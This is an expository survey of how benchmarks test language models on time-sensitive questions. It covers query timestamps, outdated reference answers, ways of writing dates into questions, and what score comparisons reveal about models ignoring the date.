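# Testing whether language models reason about time: undated questions and query timestamps

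## What an undated question leaves open

A time-sensitive question is one whose correct answer changes over time, and its wording often does not specify the time it means. "Which team does she play for?" may have had one right answer in 2023 and have another today. To test whether a language model handles time, testers therefore have to specify the time themselves. They usually attach a date of asking, called the query timestamp, to the question and mark the answer against what was true on that date.

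The problem with this method is that a model can give the right answer for a date without using the date. To see how, it helps to define a dated fact and specify how leaving out the date changes a question.

### Facts with a start and an end

Databases that keep track of change store each fact together with the period during which it held. *TwiRGCN* (2022), a paper on answering questions from such databases, has the example of Barack Obama, president of, USA, [2009, 2017]. In general a fact takes the form

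(subject, relation, object, start, end)

and the stretch from start to end is its validity interval. A question leaves one place in such a fact blank. Write q for the question and t for the reference time, the time for which the answer must be true. Then

A(q, t) = everything that fills the blank in q and gives a fact with start ≤ t < end.

A(q, t) is a set because some questions have several right answers at once. Lauriola (2026), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Temporal Dimensions in Natural Language Queries*, defines correct answers as a set for the same reason. Testers prefer questions with only one right answer, since those are easy to grade. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, look for relations that allow one holder at a time. For example, a country and a role together determine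 a single name at any moment, though the name may change later. Even for these questions, t has to be precise enough to pick out one answer, and "2017" is not enough for the president of the United States because two people held the office that year.

*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that changes only dates in the prompt. One of its questions is "Which team does Jordan Harris (ice hockey) play for?" Harris is an American defenseman in the National Hockey League (NHL), and the example uses three facts from his career there.

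| Subject | Relation | Object | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan Harris | plays for | Montreal Canadiens | spring 2022 | 19 August 2024 |
| Jordan Harris | plays for | Columbus Blue Jackets | 19 August 2024 | 1 July 2025 |
| Jordan Harris | plays for | Boston Bruins | 1 July 2025 | open |

The Columbus Blue Jackets announced that they had acquired Harris from Montreal in exchange for the forward Patrik Laine and a draft pick, and the Boston Bruins listed him among their signings of 1 July 2025. So A(q, 1 September 2024) is Columbus and A(q, 16 July 2025) is Boston, although the question is the same. "Columbus" on the July date is a stale answer, meaning one that used to be true, while "Boston" on the September date is an anachronistic answer, meaning one that became true only later.

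In this notation, the undated Harris question corresponds to a function from dates t to answers, and it has an answer only once the query timestamp supplies t.

A player's club isn't always as clear as it is in the table. According to the Boston Bruins, Harris played eight games for Boston in the 2025–26 season and four for Providence in the American Hockey League, one level down. For a date when he was playing for Providence, either club is a defensible answer. A benchmark has to use one reference answer, the one scored as correct, so a model that gives the other club loses the point.

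Whether a question is time-sensitive also depends on the period considered. Almost anything changes over a long enough period; Lauriola's example is "What's the biggest country in Europe?" Lauriola therefore counts a question as time-sensitive only if its set of correct answers changes within a stated interval. By this definition, the Harris question is time-sensitive between September 2024 and July 2025, but not from August 2025 to the end of 2026, because the answer is Boston throughout that later period.

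### Four kinds of question

Questions differ in how much they reveal about t.

Explicit-date questions state their reference time. "Record company of Queen in 1975?", an example from *Faithful Temporal Question Answering over Heterogeneous Sources* (2024), refers to 1975 whenever it is asked, so a query timestamp adds nothing to such questions.

Event-anchored questions name an event in place of a date, as in "Who was president of the United States during the 1988 Summer Olympics?" The answerer must first establish that the Seoul Games ran from 17 September to 2 October 1988, then find the president whose term covers those weeks (Ronald Reagan). *TEQUILA* (Jia, Abujabal and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that carries out these steps separately. It splits "where did neymar play during south africa world cup?" into "where did neymar play?" and "when did south africa world cup happen?",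 then keeps the teams whose periods with Neymar overlap the tournament.

Language models do not necessarily take that extra step. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports a test of whether four small open models continued prompts such as "At the time of the Higgs boson discovery at CERN, there" in the past or the present tense. When the prompt gave the year, the models' choice of tense shifted around the end of their training data. When it only named an event, the shift disappeared. This suggests that an event name is a weaker cue than a date, but the evidence is indirect because the test measured tense rather than answers to questions, and much larger models may well do better.

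Present-anchored questions refer to the present or to a time relative to it, as in "the current NBA champion", "the previous president" or "weather last week". The time they refer to changes with the date, so any benchmark that includes these questions needs its answers kept up to date.

Finally, some questions contain no time expression, such as the Harris question, where the present tense of "does play" is the only hint. Lauriola treats "average salary in HK" as equivalent to "average salary in HK today", which is surely what most people typing it into a search box want. But "today" comes from a convention about what askers mean, since the wording doesn't include it. Some unmarked questions are plainly about another time. "Under which coaches did Neymar play in Barcelona?", from Jia and colleagues, has no time word, yet the only right answers are coaches whose spell at the club overlapped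 with Neymar's.

Questions about changing facts are undated when they are present-anchored or unmarked, because neither kind names a date, year or event that fixes t. Such wording is normal, and ordinary prose often omits dates too. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that only about 20% of event mentions in TimeBank-Dense, a collection of texts with time annotations, are linked to any time expression.

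### The time of asking and the time asked about

For the Harris question, the query timestamp and the reference time are the same day. They differ when the wording contains an offset. If somebody asks in March 2026, "Which team did Jordan Harris play for last year?", the query timestamp is in 2026 but the reference time is 2025.

Lauriola handles this with a second function, α(q, u), which gives the time, or set of times, that the question refers to when u is the query timestamp. For an explicit-date question α is the same for every u, but for a present-anchored question it varies with u, so nobody can mark the answer without knowing when the question was asked. The correct answer is A(q, α(q, u)), which depends on the query timestamp only through α. A model can get α wrong, by taking "last year" to be the wrong year, or A wrong, by naming the wrong team for the right year, and the final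 answer alone may not show which mistake it made.

The phrase "last year" also refers to a period instead of a moment, which makes the Harris question awkward. He was with Columbus for the first half of 2025 and Boston for the second. Lauriola's rule requires an answer to hold over the question's whole period, so neither team qualifies. *TEQUILA* uses an overlap test for words like "in" and "during", so both teams qualify. An answer that gives both teams with their dates is correct under either rule, but a benchmark that requires a short answer cannot accept it. Testers mostly avoid the problem by choosing single days as timestamps.

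Offsets such as "last week" also need a convention. The instructions in *Memory-T1* (2025), a paper on systems that answer questions about long conversations, define "yesterday" as the day before the utterance and "last week" as the seven days ending one day before it. Someone else might use "last week" to mean the previous Monday to Sunday, which can change the answer to a question about the weather.

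Outside a benchmark, the user may type the query timestamp, or the software may insert a system-prompt date, which is a date placed in the text that the model reads before the user's message. Some models can also call a clock. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) tested conversations in which users returned after a break with a request that depended on the current time. Four of the model configurations together called the clock in 157 of 168 responses (93.5%) when the message left out the date, and in 30 of 168 (17.9%) when the message included it. A fifth configuration called it once in 42 undated turns. Many current systems therefore look up the missing time, at least when they have a clock and the request obviously needs one.

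### Memory, search and the training cutoff

Even with t, the model needs the relevant facts. A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. If the cutoff is March 2025, the training data contains no text about Harris joining Boston. Given the timestamp 16 July 2025 and no other information, the best the model can do is answer "Columbus" or decline to answer, however well it reasons about dates.

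Answering from training alone, which researchers call closed-book answering, can be hard even for the strongest models when the questions concern less famous people and recent changes. Oh and colleagues asked two models closed-book questions from 128 Wikipedia pages, with each model at its high-effort setting. GPT-6 Astra's answers matched the reference answer 21.9% of the time and Claude Fable 5.1's 7.8%. A model may have known a fact and still been marked wrong, because the scoring requires an exact match with an accepted form of the answer. Both models scored 100% at the same setting on a separate set of 128 invented records, with two dated versions of each record in the prompt. Because the records were invented, the models must have taken the answers from the prompt.

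Search software fetches pages and places them in the prompt, so the training cutoff is no longer a hard limit. The answer then depends on which pages it fetches and how old they are. In Lauriola's example, a system receives the query "results FIFA" and fetches an article headed "news today" about matches long past. Fetched pages also contain undated statements. Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey, *It's High Time*, that "today" or "next week" in a document from 4 August 2015 has to be read from that date, not the reader's. A model with search therefore has to account for the t of every page as well as the question's t.

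### Three routes to "Boston Bruins"

If a model is asked the Harris question with the timestamp 16 July 2025 and answers "Boston Bruins", it could have reasoned from the timestamp. It would have recalled the two moves and their dates, or read them on a page, and then picked the team Harris was on that day.

The model could also have repeated a fact from training and ignored the timestamp. A model with a cutoff in late 2025 may return the latest team it has seen, or the team that appears most often next to Harris's name, which may be a different one. Harris played 131 of his 172 NHL games for Montreal, so the most frequent team might well be Montreal, which is wrong on both dates. For a player who has been at one club for ten years, the latest team and the most frequent team are the same, and both are right.

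The model could also have copied the answer. If the prompt contains a version of Harris's Wikipedia page from July 2025, the information box lists his team as the Boston Bruins, and the model can find that line without reasoning about time.

All of these produce the same two words, and a marker who sees only those words has no means of telling them apart. A second date helps somewhat:

| How the model answers | 1 September 2024 | 16 July 2025 |
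|---|---|---|
| Works from the timestamp | Columbus, right | Boston, right |
| Repeats the latest fact, cutoff late 2025 | Boston, wrong | Boston, right |
| Repeats the latest fact, cutoff March 2025 | Columbus, right | Columbus, wrong |
| Copies a page from July 2025 | Boston, wrong | Boston, right |
| Copies a page that matches each date | Columbus, right | Boston, right |

Asking about both dates exposes a model that always gives the same answer, but not one that copies its answer from a page when the search software has already found the right version, because the software has then matched the page to the date for the model.

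If a model always gives the answer c, its score on a question is the share of timestamps that fall inside c's validity interval, so the score depends on which dates the tester chooses. Suppose a tester asks about Harris as of the first of every month from September 2024 to December 2026. Of these 28 timestamps, 18 fall on or after 1 July 2025, so a model that always answers "Boston" scores 64% without using the dates. If the tester starts in July 2025 instead, the same model scores 100%. Timestamps that cluster near the present favour the latest answer in the training data, provided that the fact has not changed since the cutoff.

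One response is to check the dates or evidence that come with an answer as well as the answer itself. Kim and colleagues checked the dates in models' explanations and found correct answers with wrong dates attached, 21.7% on average. In one case, the model correctly named the current monarch of Sweden but got the start of his reign wrong. *Faithful Temporal Question Answering over Heterogeneous Sources* sets a stricter condition, that the evidence for an answer must itself contain a time expression that fits the question. An undated page that lists Harris's team as Boston would fail. These checks catch some lucky answers, but they cannot rule out a model that picks the latest team first and attaches a correct date to it afterwards.

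## Audits of existing question sets

The Harris question comes from an experiment about time, but most undated questions in benchmarks got there by accident. Someone collected questions from a search engine or a quiz site, recorded the answers that were right then, and published both without a date. Several research groups have since reviewed these sets to count such questions and see how the old answers affect models' scores.

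### How many questions change

Research groups draw the line between stable and time-sensitive questions in different places. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) classed 10.2% of Natural Questions, a 2019 set of real Google queries, as time-sensitive, based on a majority vote over three labels that a language model gave each question. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) put the share at 18%, using a small classifier trained on questions that people had typed to a chat assistant. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) describes a manual check of 2,000 questions from AmbigNQ, a set derived from Natural Questions, in which the researchers removed 321 (16%) because their answers change.

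They kept another 28 whose answers change slowly and flagged them for later checking. One asks for the most populous country in the world, with India as the answer. But Jiang and colleagues use nearly the same question as their opening example of an outdated benchmark, because SelfAware, a question set from 2023, still lists China as the answer.

In the other sets that Pletenev and colleagues ran through their classifier, the share of questions whose answers change over time was 17% for MuSiQue, 12% for SQuAD, 10% for HotpotQA, 6% for TriviaQA and close to zero for 2WikiMultihopQA. A question that specifies a year usually has a fixed answer, so the questions counted here are mostly undated. Audits with other aims also find undated questions. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which looks for defective test items of every kind, lists one with the reference answer "Ghana" that does not accept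 "Ivory Coast". Ghana would be right only for some earlier period, which the question does not specify.

### What old answers do to scores

Although a tenth of a question set is a small share, the score on that tenth can be badly off. Jiang and colleagues measured the effect for five factuality benchmarks and eight language models. On 18 and 19 July 2025 they searched the web for the current answer to every time-sensitive question, trying Wikipedia first and Google if that failed, and used language models to extract the answers. A language model then judged whether two answers stated the same fact.

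Each question now has three answers: r, the benchmark's reference answer; w, the answer from the web; and m, the answer of the model under test. With N time-sensitive questions, and # for "number of questions where", the three metrics are

Dataset Drift Score = #(r ≠ w) / N

Evaluation Misleading Rate = #(m = w and m ≠ r) / N

Temporal Alignment Gap = #(m = w) / N − #(m = r) / N

The drift score is the share of reference answers that no longer hold, so it does not depend on the model being tested. The misleading rate is the share of questions on which a model gives the current answer and is marked wrong. The gap is positive when a model's answers match current facts more often than they match the benchmark. It equals the misleading rate minus the share of questions on which the model gives the outdated answer and is marked correct, so subtracting the gap from the misleading rate gives that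 second share.

| Benchmark | Released | Time-sensitive questions | Drift score | Misleading rate, GPT-4o-mini | Alignment gap, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 251 of 11,313 (2.2%) | 37.1% | 19.9% | +7.6 |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 450 of 3,270 (13.8%) | 63.8% | 17.1% | +4.4 |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 798 of 7,830 (10.2%) | 24.2% | 24.1% | +13.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 160 of 817 (19.6%) | 36.9% | 23.1% | +15.6 |
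| SelfAware | 2023 | 276 of 2,475 (11.2%) | 28.3% | 22.1% | +14.9 |

According to the published figures, between 24.19% and 63.78% of the time-sensitive reference answers were out of date by July 2025, but both ends of that range look wrong.

If a model's answer matches both the reference r and the current answer w, the reference has not drifted. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 77.78% of the questions, including 17.11% where that answer didn't match the reference. Its answer matched both on the other 60.67%, so at most 39.33% of BoolQ's references can have drifted. A reference must have drifted wherever the model's answer matches only one of r and w. For GPT-4o-mini that happened on about 30% of BoolQ and 35% of Natural Questions, so the drift score of 24.19% for Natural Questions is too low. The model that compared the answers agreed with human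 checkers 97% of the time, so its mistakes can hardly explain gaps of 11 and 24 points. The two inconsistent scores are also identical, to the second decimal, to the share of current answers that another tested model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave on the same two benchmarks, which suggests a copying mistake. The other three drift scores fit the bounds to within about a point, and about a third is the safest estimate of how many references have drifted.

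The misleading rate matters more for comparing models. It ranges from 7.6% (Llama 3.1 8B on BoolQ) to 24.1% (GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions). A model has to know the current answer to lose a point for it, so better-informed models lose the most points this way. GPT-4o-mini also got credit for outdated answers on Natural Questions about 11% of the time.

These percentages are shares of the time-sensitive questions only. Over each whole benchmark, marking current answers wrong lowers GPT-4o-mini's score by about 0.4 points on TriviaQA, 2.5 on Natural Questions and 4.5 on TruthfulQA. The net loss is smaller because the model also gets credit for some outdated answers. A loss of this size can reverse the ranking of two models with close scores, but it won't make a weak model look strong.

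BoolQ supplies a short passage with each question. Without the passages, the alignment gap was positive for four of the eight models, including GPT-4o-mini (+4.4) and Ministral 8B (+4.9). With the passages, it was negative for all eight, and those two fell to −14.9 and −15.8. Only Llama 2 7B's gap barely changed. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the old text made models revert to obsolete answers. This is a fair warning about search systems that fetch old pages, but a weaker criticism of the models, since BoolQ is a reading test and a model that answers from the passage is doing the task.

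Retrieval errors are another limit of the study. Human checkers judged 89.5% of a sample of 105 web answers to be accurate. A wrong web answer will usually differ from a correct reference, so these errors alone could add up to ten points to a drift score. The models are also small and old. Seven are open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, the eighth is GPT-4o-mini, and all are from 2023 and 2024. Today's models know more recent facts and probably lose more points to outdated references, but these results can't establish that.

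### Finding the questions that need a date

In *Detecting Temporal Ambiguity in Questions*, Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues (2024) tested how well software can find temporally ambiguous questions, which is the first step in repairing a question set. They built TempAmbiQA, a collection of 8,162 hand-labelled questions from three older sets. Their annotators count a question as temporally ambiguous if its answer varies over time or if it can be split into several unambiguous versions. By this rule, "Who was a Governor of India?" is ambiguous and "Who was the first female Governor of India?" is not. Some questions that name an event are also ambiguous, such as "Who won the World Cup when it was held in South America?", because South America has hosted five men's tournaments.

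The annotators found 3,879 questions (47.5%) to be ambiguous. This share is weak evidence of how common ambiguous questions are elsewhere, because some of the collection came from questions already identified as temporally ambiguous in an earlier set.

The best detection method, which follows from the definition, adds "as of 2001" to the question, gets a model's answer, repeats this for other years, and flags the question if two answers differ. With a 110-billion-parameter Qwen model and comparisons at five-year steps, it found 84% of the ambiguous questions, but 40% of the questions it flagged were not ambiguous. Its F1 score, which combines the two kinds of error, was 0.70. GPT-4, given only the question and no examples, flagged almost everything and scored 0.65. Flagging every question scores 0.64, so 0.70 is only a small improvement.

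The method depends on which facts the model has memorized. If the model hasn't memorized the history, it may give the same answer for every year, and the method misses an ambiguous question. If it guesses, it gives different answers to a question that has only one answer, and the method wrongly flags the question as ambiguous. The many false alarms are consistent with guessing.

Larger and newer models should be better at detecting this problem, but they also need to show it in their answers. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognise ambiguous questions to some extent when asked to judge them, but that their ordinary answers don't reflect this, especially when the prompt includes context. The finding covers ambiguity in general, of which time is only one possible source.

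A yes/no label also doesn't show how fast an answer changes. A central bank's interest rate and a country's monarch are both time-sensitive, but only the interest rate needs checking every month or two. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts 4,031 questions by the expected time until the answer changes. The dataset, RecencyQA, has twelve classes: an hour, a few hours, a day, a few days, a week, a few weeks, a month, a few months, a year, a few years, many years, and never. A second label records whether a question's class stays the same. The answer to "Who is leading the Olympic medal table?" changes by the hour during the Games and not at all between them, so its class varies. The class varies for 1,121 of the questions.

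Language models assigned these labels. Llama 3.3 70B classified each question thirteen times, and the most frequent class became the label. With twelve classes, a label could win with as few as two votes. In a human check of 240 questions, the annotators' majority agreed with the class 76% of the time and with the steady/unsteady label 78% of the time. If the thirteen runs disagreed, the researchers labelled the question unsteady, even if three other models had voted it steady. They later report that unsteady questions are harder for models, but the labelling method partly explains this, because many of those questions are ones the labelling model classified inconsistently.

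Six open models of up to 72 billion parameters then predicted the class. The best, Gemma 3 27B, was right 40% of the time from the question alone and 52% with a few worked examples in the prompt. Its prediction was within one class of the label 79% of the time, so it could roughly estimate how quickly things change.

The researchers then added a short description of the situation, such as whether the Games are on. Gemma's accuracy with worked examples rose from 41.5% to 49.4% on unsteady questions but only from 56.1% to 56.4% on steady ones. In the paper's table, accuracy on steady questions rose in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompting style, although Piryani and colleagues conclude that context often harms performance on these questions.

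The most telling test gave Gemma the same question with two different situations, each with a different correct class. Gemma got each situation right a little under half the time (46.7% and 45.1%), but got both right only 14.8% of the time, compared with about 21% if the two results were independent. When it got one situation right, it was therefore less likely to get the other right, as expected if it tends to give the same class whatever the situation. This is the same failure as answering "Boston" for both Harris dates, here in a mid-sized open model.

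### Refreshing the answer or stamping the question

A drift score of 37% means that the reference answer differs from the web answer on 37% of the questions. Most of those reference answers were right when they were written. In the notation used for the Harris question, the reference is A(q, t₀), where t₀ is the date of writing, and the web answer is A(q, July 2025), so both can be right for their own dates. For example, one question that Pletenev and colleagues collected from Natural Questions asks which city will host the next Winter Olympics. The reference is Beijing, which was right from the end of the 2018 Games until the 2022 Games began.

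Testers can repair such an item by replacing Beijing with today's answer, or by keeping Beijing and adding the date to the question.

Refreshing the answers suits a tester who wants to know whether a model is up to date, but it has to be done repeatedly. Pletenev and colleagues gave Milan as the answer for 2025. The Milan Games took place in February 2026, and the right answer is now the French Alps, so the correction lasted about a year. Each round takes searching and checking, and the July 2025 searches, in which software did most of the work, had a 10% error rate. Self-updating benchmarks automate the job, but Pletenev and colleagues consider their cost high.

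Changing the answer key also makes new scores incomparable with older ones. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 49% on the old version of a benchmark of office tasks and 57% on the corrected one, though the corrections had nothing to do with dates. A tester who updates answers every year has to rerun the old models each time or give up comparing scores across years.

Stamping keeps the answer key fixed, so old and new models face the same test. The right date is hard to find because t₀ was never recorded for most question sets, and the release date is a poor substitute. One question in TriviaQA, released in July 2017, is who is fifth in line to the throne, and the reference answer is Princess Beatrice. She held that place until Prince George's birth in July 2013. By the time the benchmark appeared, the right answer was Prince Harry, so stamping the question with the release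 date would make its outdated reference answer wrong.

A stamp can also be too coarse. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh et al., 2026) stamps 113 of its 144 questions with a year. The prompt tells the model to read "current", "latest" and similar words as referring to that year, and to use the end of the year when it needs an exact point. The grading model is instructed not to replace the reference with newer facts, and human reviewers check each reference against its target time instead of the day of review. This is careful work, but a hockey player can change teams within a year. If someone had written "Columbus" as Harris's team in March 2025, the stamp "2025" with the end-of-year rule would make Boston the right answer. Even in this study, 76% of the annotation errors were answers that had changed, and in another 10% the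 source page no longer supported the answer.

Questions that state a date are also less natural, since few people add "as of 2019" to what they type. A good score on these questions doesn't show that a model knows today's facts.

Testers can also delete the time-sensitive questions, as *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* did with its 321. Pletenev and colleagues recommend this for general question sets and offer their classifier as a way to do it. Deletion is easy and sensible unless the test is meant to measure how models reason about time, in which case it removes the questions the test needs.

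Stamping is better than refreshing for testing whether a model reasons about time, because refreshing leaves each question with only the latest date, which favours a model that repeats the newest fact. Refreshed answers can still be used in a two-date test like the one for Harris, which would pair the old reference with its own date and the new answer with today's date.

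## Tests that attach a fixed date to each question

To attach a date to a question, a tester has to choose where to put the date and how to word it, then find the answer that was correct on that date. Search researchers were already attaching dates to queries before anyone tested language models this way. Temporalia, a task run by the Japanese NTCIR workshops for evaluating search technology, gave each query a date on which somebody had supposedly typed it. NTCIR Temporalia's *Task Description* lists sample queries, all dated 28 February 2013, and sorts them into past, recent, future and timeless. "Release date for ios7" counts as a future query because Apple didn't release that system until September 2013, though a year later the same query would have been about the past.

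The next edition kept the date in its own field. In NTCIR's data description, an entry has a query_string, such as "quote of the day", and a query_issue_time, such as 1 May 2013. Participants estimated what kind of result the searcher wanted and didn't have to answer the query. In *Overview of NTCIR-12 Temporal Information Access (Temporalia-2) Task*, Joho, Jatowt and colleagues explain that the reference came from crowd workers' votes. For "Australian Open", a tournament held in January, about 45% of the votes went to future, 45% to timeless and 9% to past. But within each edition, the sample queries all have the same date, so software that ignored the field could still do well on them if it was designed with that date in mind.

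### Ways of writing the date

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, put the year in front of the text in both training and testing, in the form "year: 2014". In training, each news sentence began with the year of its article. In testing, the model had to complete an unfinished sentence such as "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for", where the right answer is Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019. The model learns P(y | t ⊕ x), the probability of the answer y given the year t joined to the text x, whereas an ordinary model learns P(y | x).

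Such a prefix only suits models trained with it. For other models, testers write the date in ordinary English. In *SituatedQA*, Zhang and Choi (2021) add "as of" and a date to the end of the question, as in "Who went number 1 in the WNBA draft as of 2017?" They expected this wording to resemble questions already used to train models, and estimated that about 10% of the questions in NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions, contain a phrase that fixes a time or a place. In *A Dataset for Answering Time-Sensitive Questions*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2021) build the date into the question from the start, with phrases like "in 2007" or "before 2010".

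Both wordings state the reference time. That is enough for the Harris question, where the time of asking is also the time asked about, but it becomes confusing if the question already contains "last year". *StreamingQA* (Liška, Kočiský et al., 2022) states the time of asking instead. Its input opens with a sentence such as "Today is Wednesday, May 6, 2020", followed by the unchanged question, much as chat software inserts a date in the system prompt. *RUMBA* (Shevtsova, Glebkina et al., 2026) puts the date after the question, in a labelled line that also gives the weekday, which helps with phrases like "last Friday".

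Here is the Harris question in each form, for 16 July 2025:

| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| Year prefix | year: 2025 Jordan Harris plays for ___ |
| Date inside the question | Which team did Jordan Harris play for in July 2025? |
| "As of" phrase | Which team does Jordan Harris play for as of July 16, 2025? |
| Opening sentence | Today is Wednesday, July 16, 2025. Which team does Jordan Harris play for? |
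| Labelled line | Which team does Jordan Harris play for? Question timestamp (current date): July 16, 2025, weekday: Wednesday |

The year prefix doesn't determine the answer, because Harris had two clubs in 2025. Dhingra and colleagues left finer dates, such as months and days, for later work.

The last two forms keep the user's wording, which matters because people rarely type dates. Joho and colleagues cite a study that found time expressions in about 1.5% of queries in AOL search logs, and Zhang and Choi found that 5.1% of NQ-Open questions contain a year.

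### Finding the answer for each date

Dhingra and colleagues generated their test automatically from a November 2020 copy of Wikidata, a public database of facts with start and end dates. They kept the facts that began or ended after 2010, then chose the nine relations with the most subjects whose answer had changed. For each relation, they wrote a template by hand, filled it in for the 1,000 most frequent subjects, and made one query for every year in which a fact was valid. The result, TempLAMA, has 50,310 queries over 11 years. If two facts overlap in a year, both answers count, so either club is correct for Ronaldo in 2018, the year he moved.

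Zhang and Choi defined the task as answering a question correctly for a given type of context (time or place) and a value for it. Human annotators first labelled about 9,000 questions from four older datasets as dependent on time or not, and at least two had to agree. Roughly 16.5% of NQ-Open questions depended on when or where they were asked. Later audits of Natural Questions found similar shares, counting only time-sensitive questions, of 10% to 18%. The share in the finished dataset is higher only because Zhang and Choi oversampled questions whose answers come from tables, which change more often.

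For each time-dependent question from NQ-Open, an annotator searched a February 2021 copy of Wikipedia and wrote a short timeline with the current answer, the previous one, and the dates when each began and ended. Software then turned the timeline into dated questions in two ways. "Start" questions use the date on which an answer became true. "Sampled" questions use a random date between an answer's start and end, with at most two per answer. "Static" questions have answers that don't change, and each has a random date from 2018 to March 2021.

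A second annotator accepted only 70% of the dated answers as correct, so many needed revision. Zhang and Choi answered 100 of the finished questions themselves and matched the reference answers 57% of the time, partly because two people often word the same answer differently. A model's score of 25% on this test should therefore be compared with the human score of 57% rather than with 100%.

Liška and colleagues started with dated text instead, using about 11 million English news articles from 2007 to 2020. They picked an article and a plausible date on which somebody might ask about it, then had a language model or a person write a question that the article answers. "Recent" questions are dated within 30 days of the article's publication, while "past" questions are dated in 2020 and can use articles from any time since 2007. The evaluation set has about 28,000 generated questions and 8,800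 written by people. This method produces many dated questions, but each one normally has a single date, while a timeline gives two or more dates for the same question.

### How much a model loses by ignoring the date

Dhingra and colleagues trained a second model on the same news without the years. Its input for a TempLAMA query is the same for every year, so it can give only one answer to that query. They scored the models with F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, here from 0 to 100. On 2010 to 2018, the years the training news covered, the second model scored 28.1 and the model with the year prefix scored 29.6, a difference of 1.5 points.

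The reason is the same as for the earlier model that always answers "Boston". Ronaldo played for Real Madrid from 2009 to 2018, so a model that always answers "Real Madrid" is right in all nine of those years. TempLAMA has one query per year, so long-lasting facts supply more queries than short ones. The date-blind model did relatively well on answers that stayed true for a long time, but worse than single-year models on answers that held for less than five years.

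The models had about 0.7 billion parameters, and most of their errors probably came from missing knowledge, so the scores are outdated. The comparison is still worth copying, because without the same model's score on undated questions, nobody can tell how much of its score on dated questions is due to the date.

Zhang and Choi also have such a baseline. Their better system retrieved Wikipedia passages and extracted an answer from them. The table gives its exact-match scores on the test set as percentages.

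| Input to the retrieval system | Static (400) | Sampled date (1,472) | Start date (923) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 44.2 | 16.0 | 14.2 | 19.4 |
| Question with "as of" date | 28.8 | 15.9 | 18.5 | 18.6 |
| The same, after further training on dated questions | 39.8 | 17.2 | 24.9 | 23.0 |

Adding the date lowered the total score slightly. It raised the score on start dates but lowered it by 15.4 points on questions whose answer never changes. Zhang and Choi write that this loss was especially large for their closed-book model, but in their table that model lost only 7.7 points. Both systems treated "as of 2019" as extra words to match.

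The columns for sampled and start dates support this reading. Adding the date to the question and training the system further raised its score by 10.7 points on start dates, but by only 1.2 on sampled dates, which fall inside the interval. The system had done slightly worse on start dates than on sampled dates, and it now did 7.7 points better. A start date often appears in the text next to the answer ("signed on 1 July 2025"), so a system can find it by matching strings. A date in the middle of an interval usually doesn't appear near the answer, so the system has to work out that it lies between two others.

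TimeQA, a test by Chen and colleagues, has easy questions that use the boundary dates of a fact and hard questions that use dates in between. For example, if an article lists "Cleveland Cavaliers (2003–2010)", a question about LeBron James's team in 2007 is hard. The best system scored about 60% on the easy questions and 45% on the hard ones, on which people scored 87%. A test is therefore easier if its questions use only the dates on which something changed.

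Zhang and Choi also counted how often a wrong answer was right for another date. The best version of their retrieval system scored 23.0% against the answer for the stated date and 29.7% if any answer on the timeline counted, so about 7% of its answers were right only for another date.

### Answers that changed after training

Zhang and Choi also asked the same kind of questions without dates and graded the answers against the facts as of February 2021. They split the questions by whether the answer had changed since 2018, when most of the systems' training questions were written. With a Wikipedia copy from December 2018, the retrieval system answered 27.3% of the unchanged questions correctly and 7.2% of the changed ones. Switching to the February 2021 copy raised accuracy on the changed questions only to 11.5%, leaving a gap of 15 points between the two groups. Further training on newer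 answers raised it to 17.2%.

The main problem came after the search step. With the 2021 copy, the top 50 passages contained the current answer for 60% of the changed questions, but the system gave that answer in only 11.5% of cases. Zhang and Choi conclude that updating the documents isn't enough to keep a system current. One likely reason is that the part of the system that reads the passages had learned the older answers from its training questions.

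All of these systems are obsolete, and simple versions of the task are now easy for strong models, which scored perfectly on the invented records of Oh and colleagues. Facts that change in real life have remained harder. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance dropped by 6% to 31% on evolving facts in the 2025 evolveQA benchmark, and that models often gave an outdated answer when answering freely even when they could pick the current one from a list. This suggests that the models had learned the newer fact but tended to give the older one.

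### "Three months ago"

A question with a fixed date can also refer to time relative to that date. For generated questions about past articles, Liška and colleagues' program chose at random between adding the month and year ("in May 2017") and adding a relative phrase based on the time between the article and the question date. If the gap was under a week, the relative phrase was left empty. For longer gaps, the program used "a week ago", then a number of weeks up to eight weeks, a number of months up to two years, and a number of years beyond that.

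Their best-documented system, which retrieved articles and then generated an answer, had an F1 of 0.711 on questions with no time phrase, 0.469 with a month and year, and 0.359 with a relative phrase. The first score isn't comparable with the others, because the questions without a phrase were about events of the last few weeks. The other two are comparable, or nearly so, since the phrases were assigned at random, and F1 was 11 points lower with a relative phrase than with a month and year.

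Some of that loss comes from errors in resolving the relative phrases, and some from the phrases themselves, which are less precise than the absolute ones. For articles more than two years old, which most of these were, the absolute phrase names a month, while the relative phrase gives only a number of years. One published example, with a question date of 8 May 2020, is "Which hospital is Jamie Cooper receiving treatment at 13 years ago?" The article is from 1 November 2007, twelve and a half years earlier, and the program rounded up. A system that subtracts exactly 13 years gets May 2007, six months before the article appeared.

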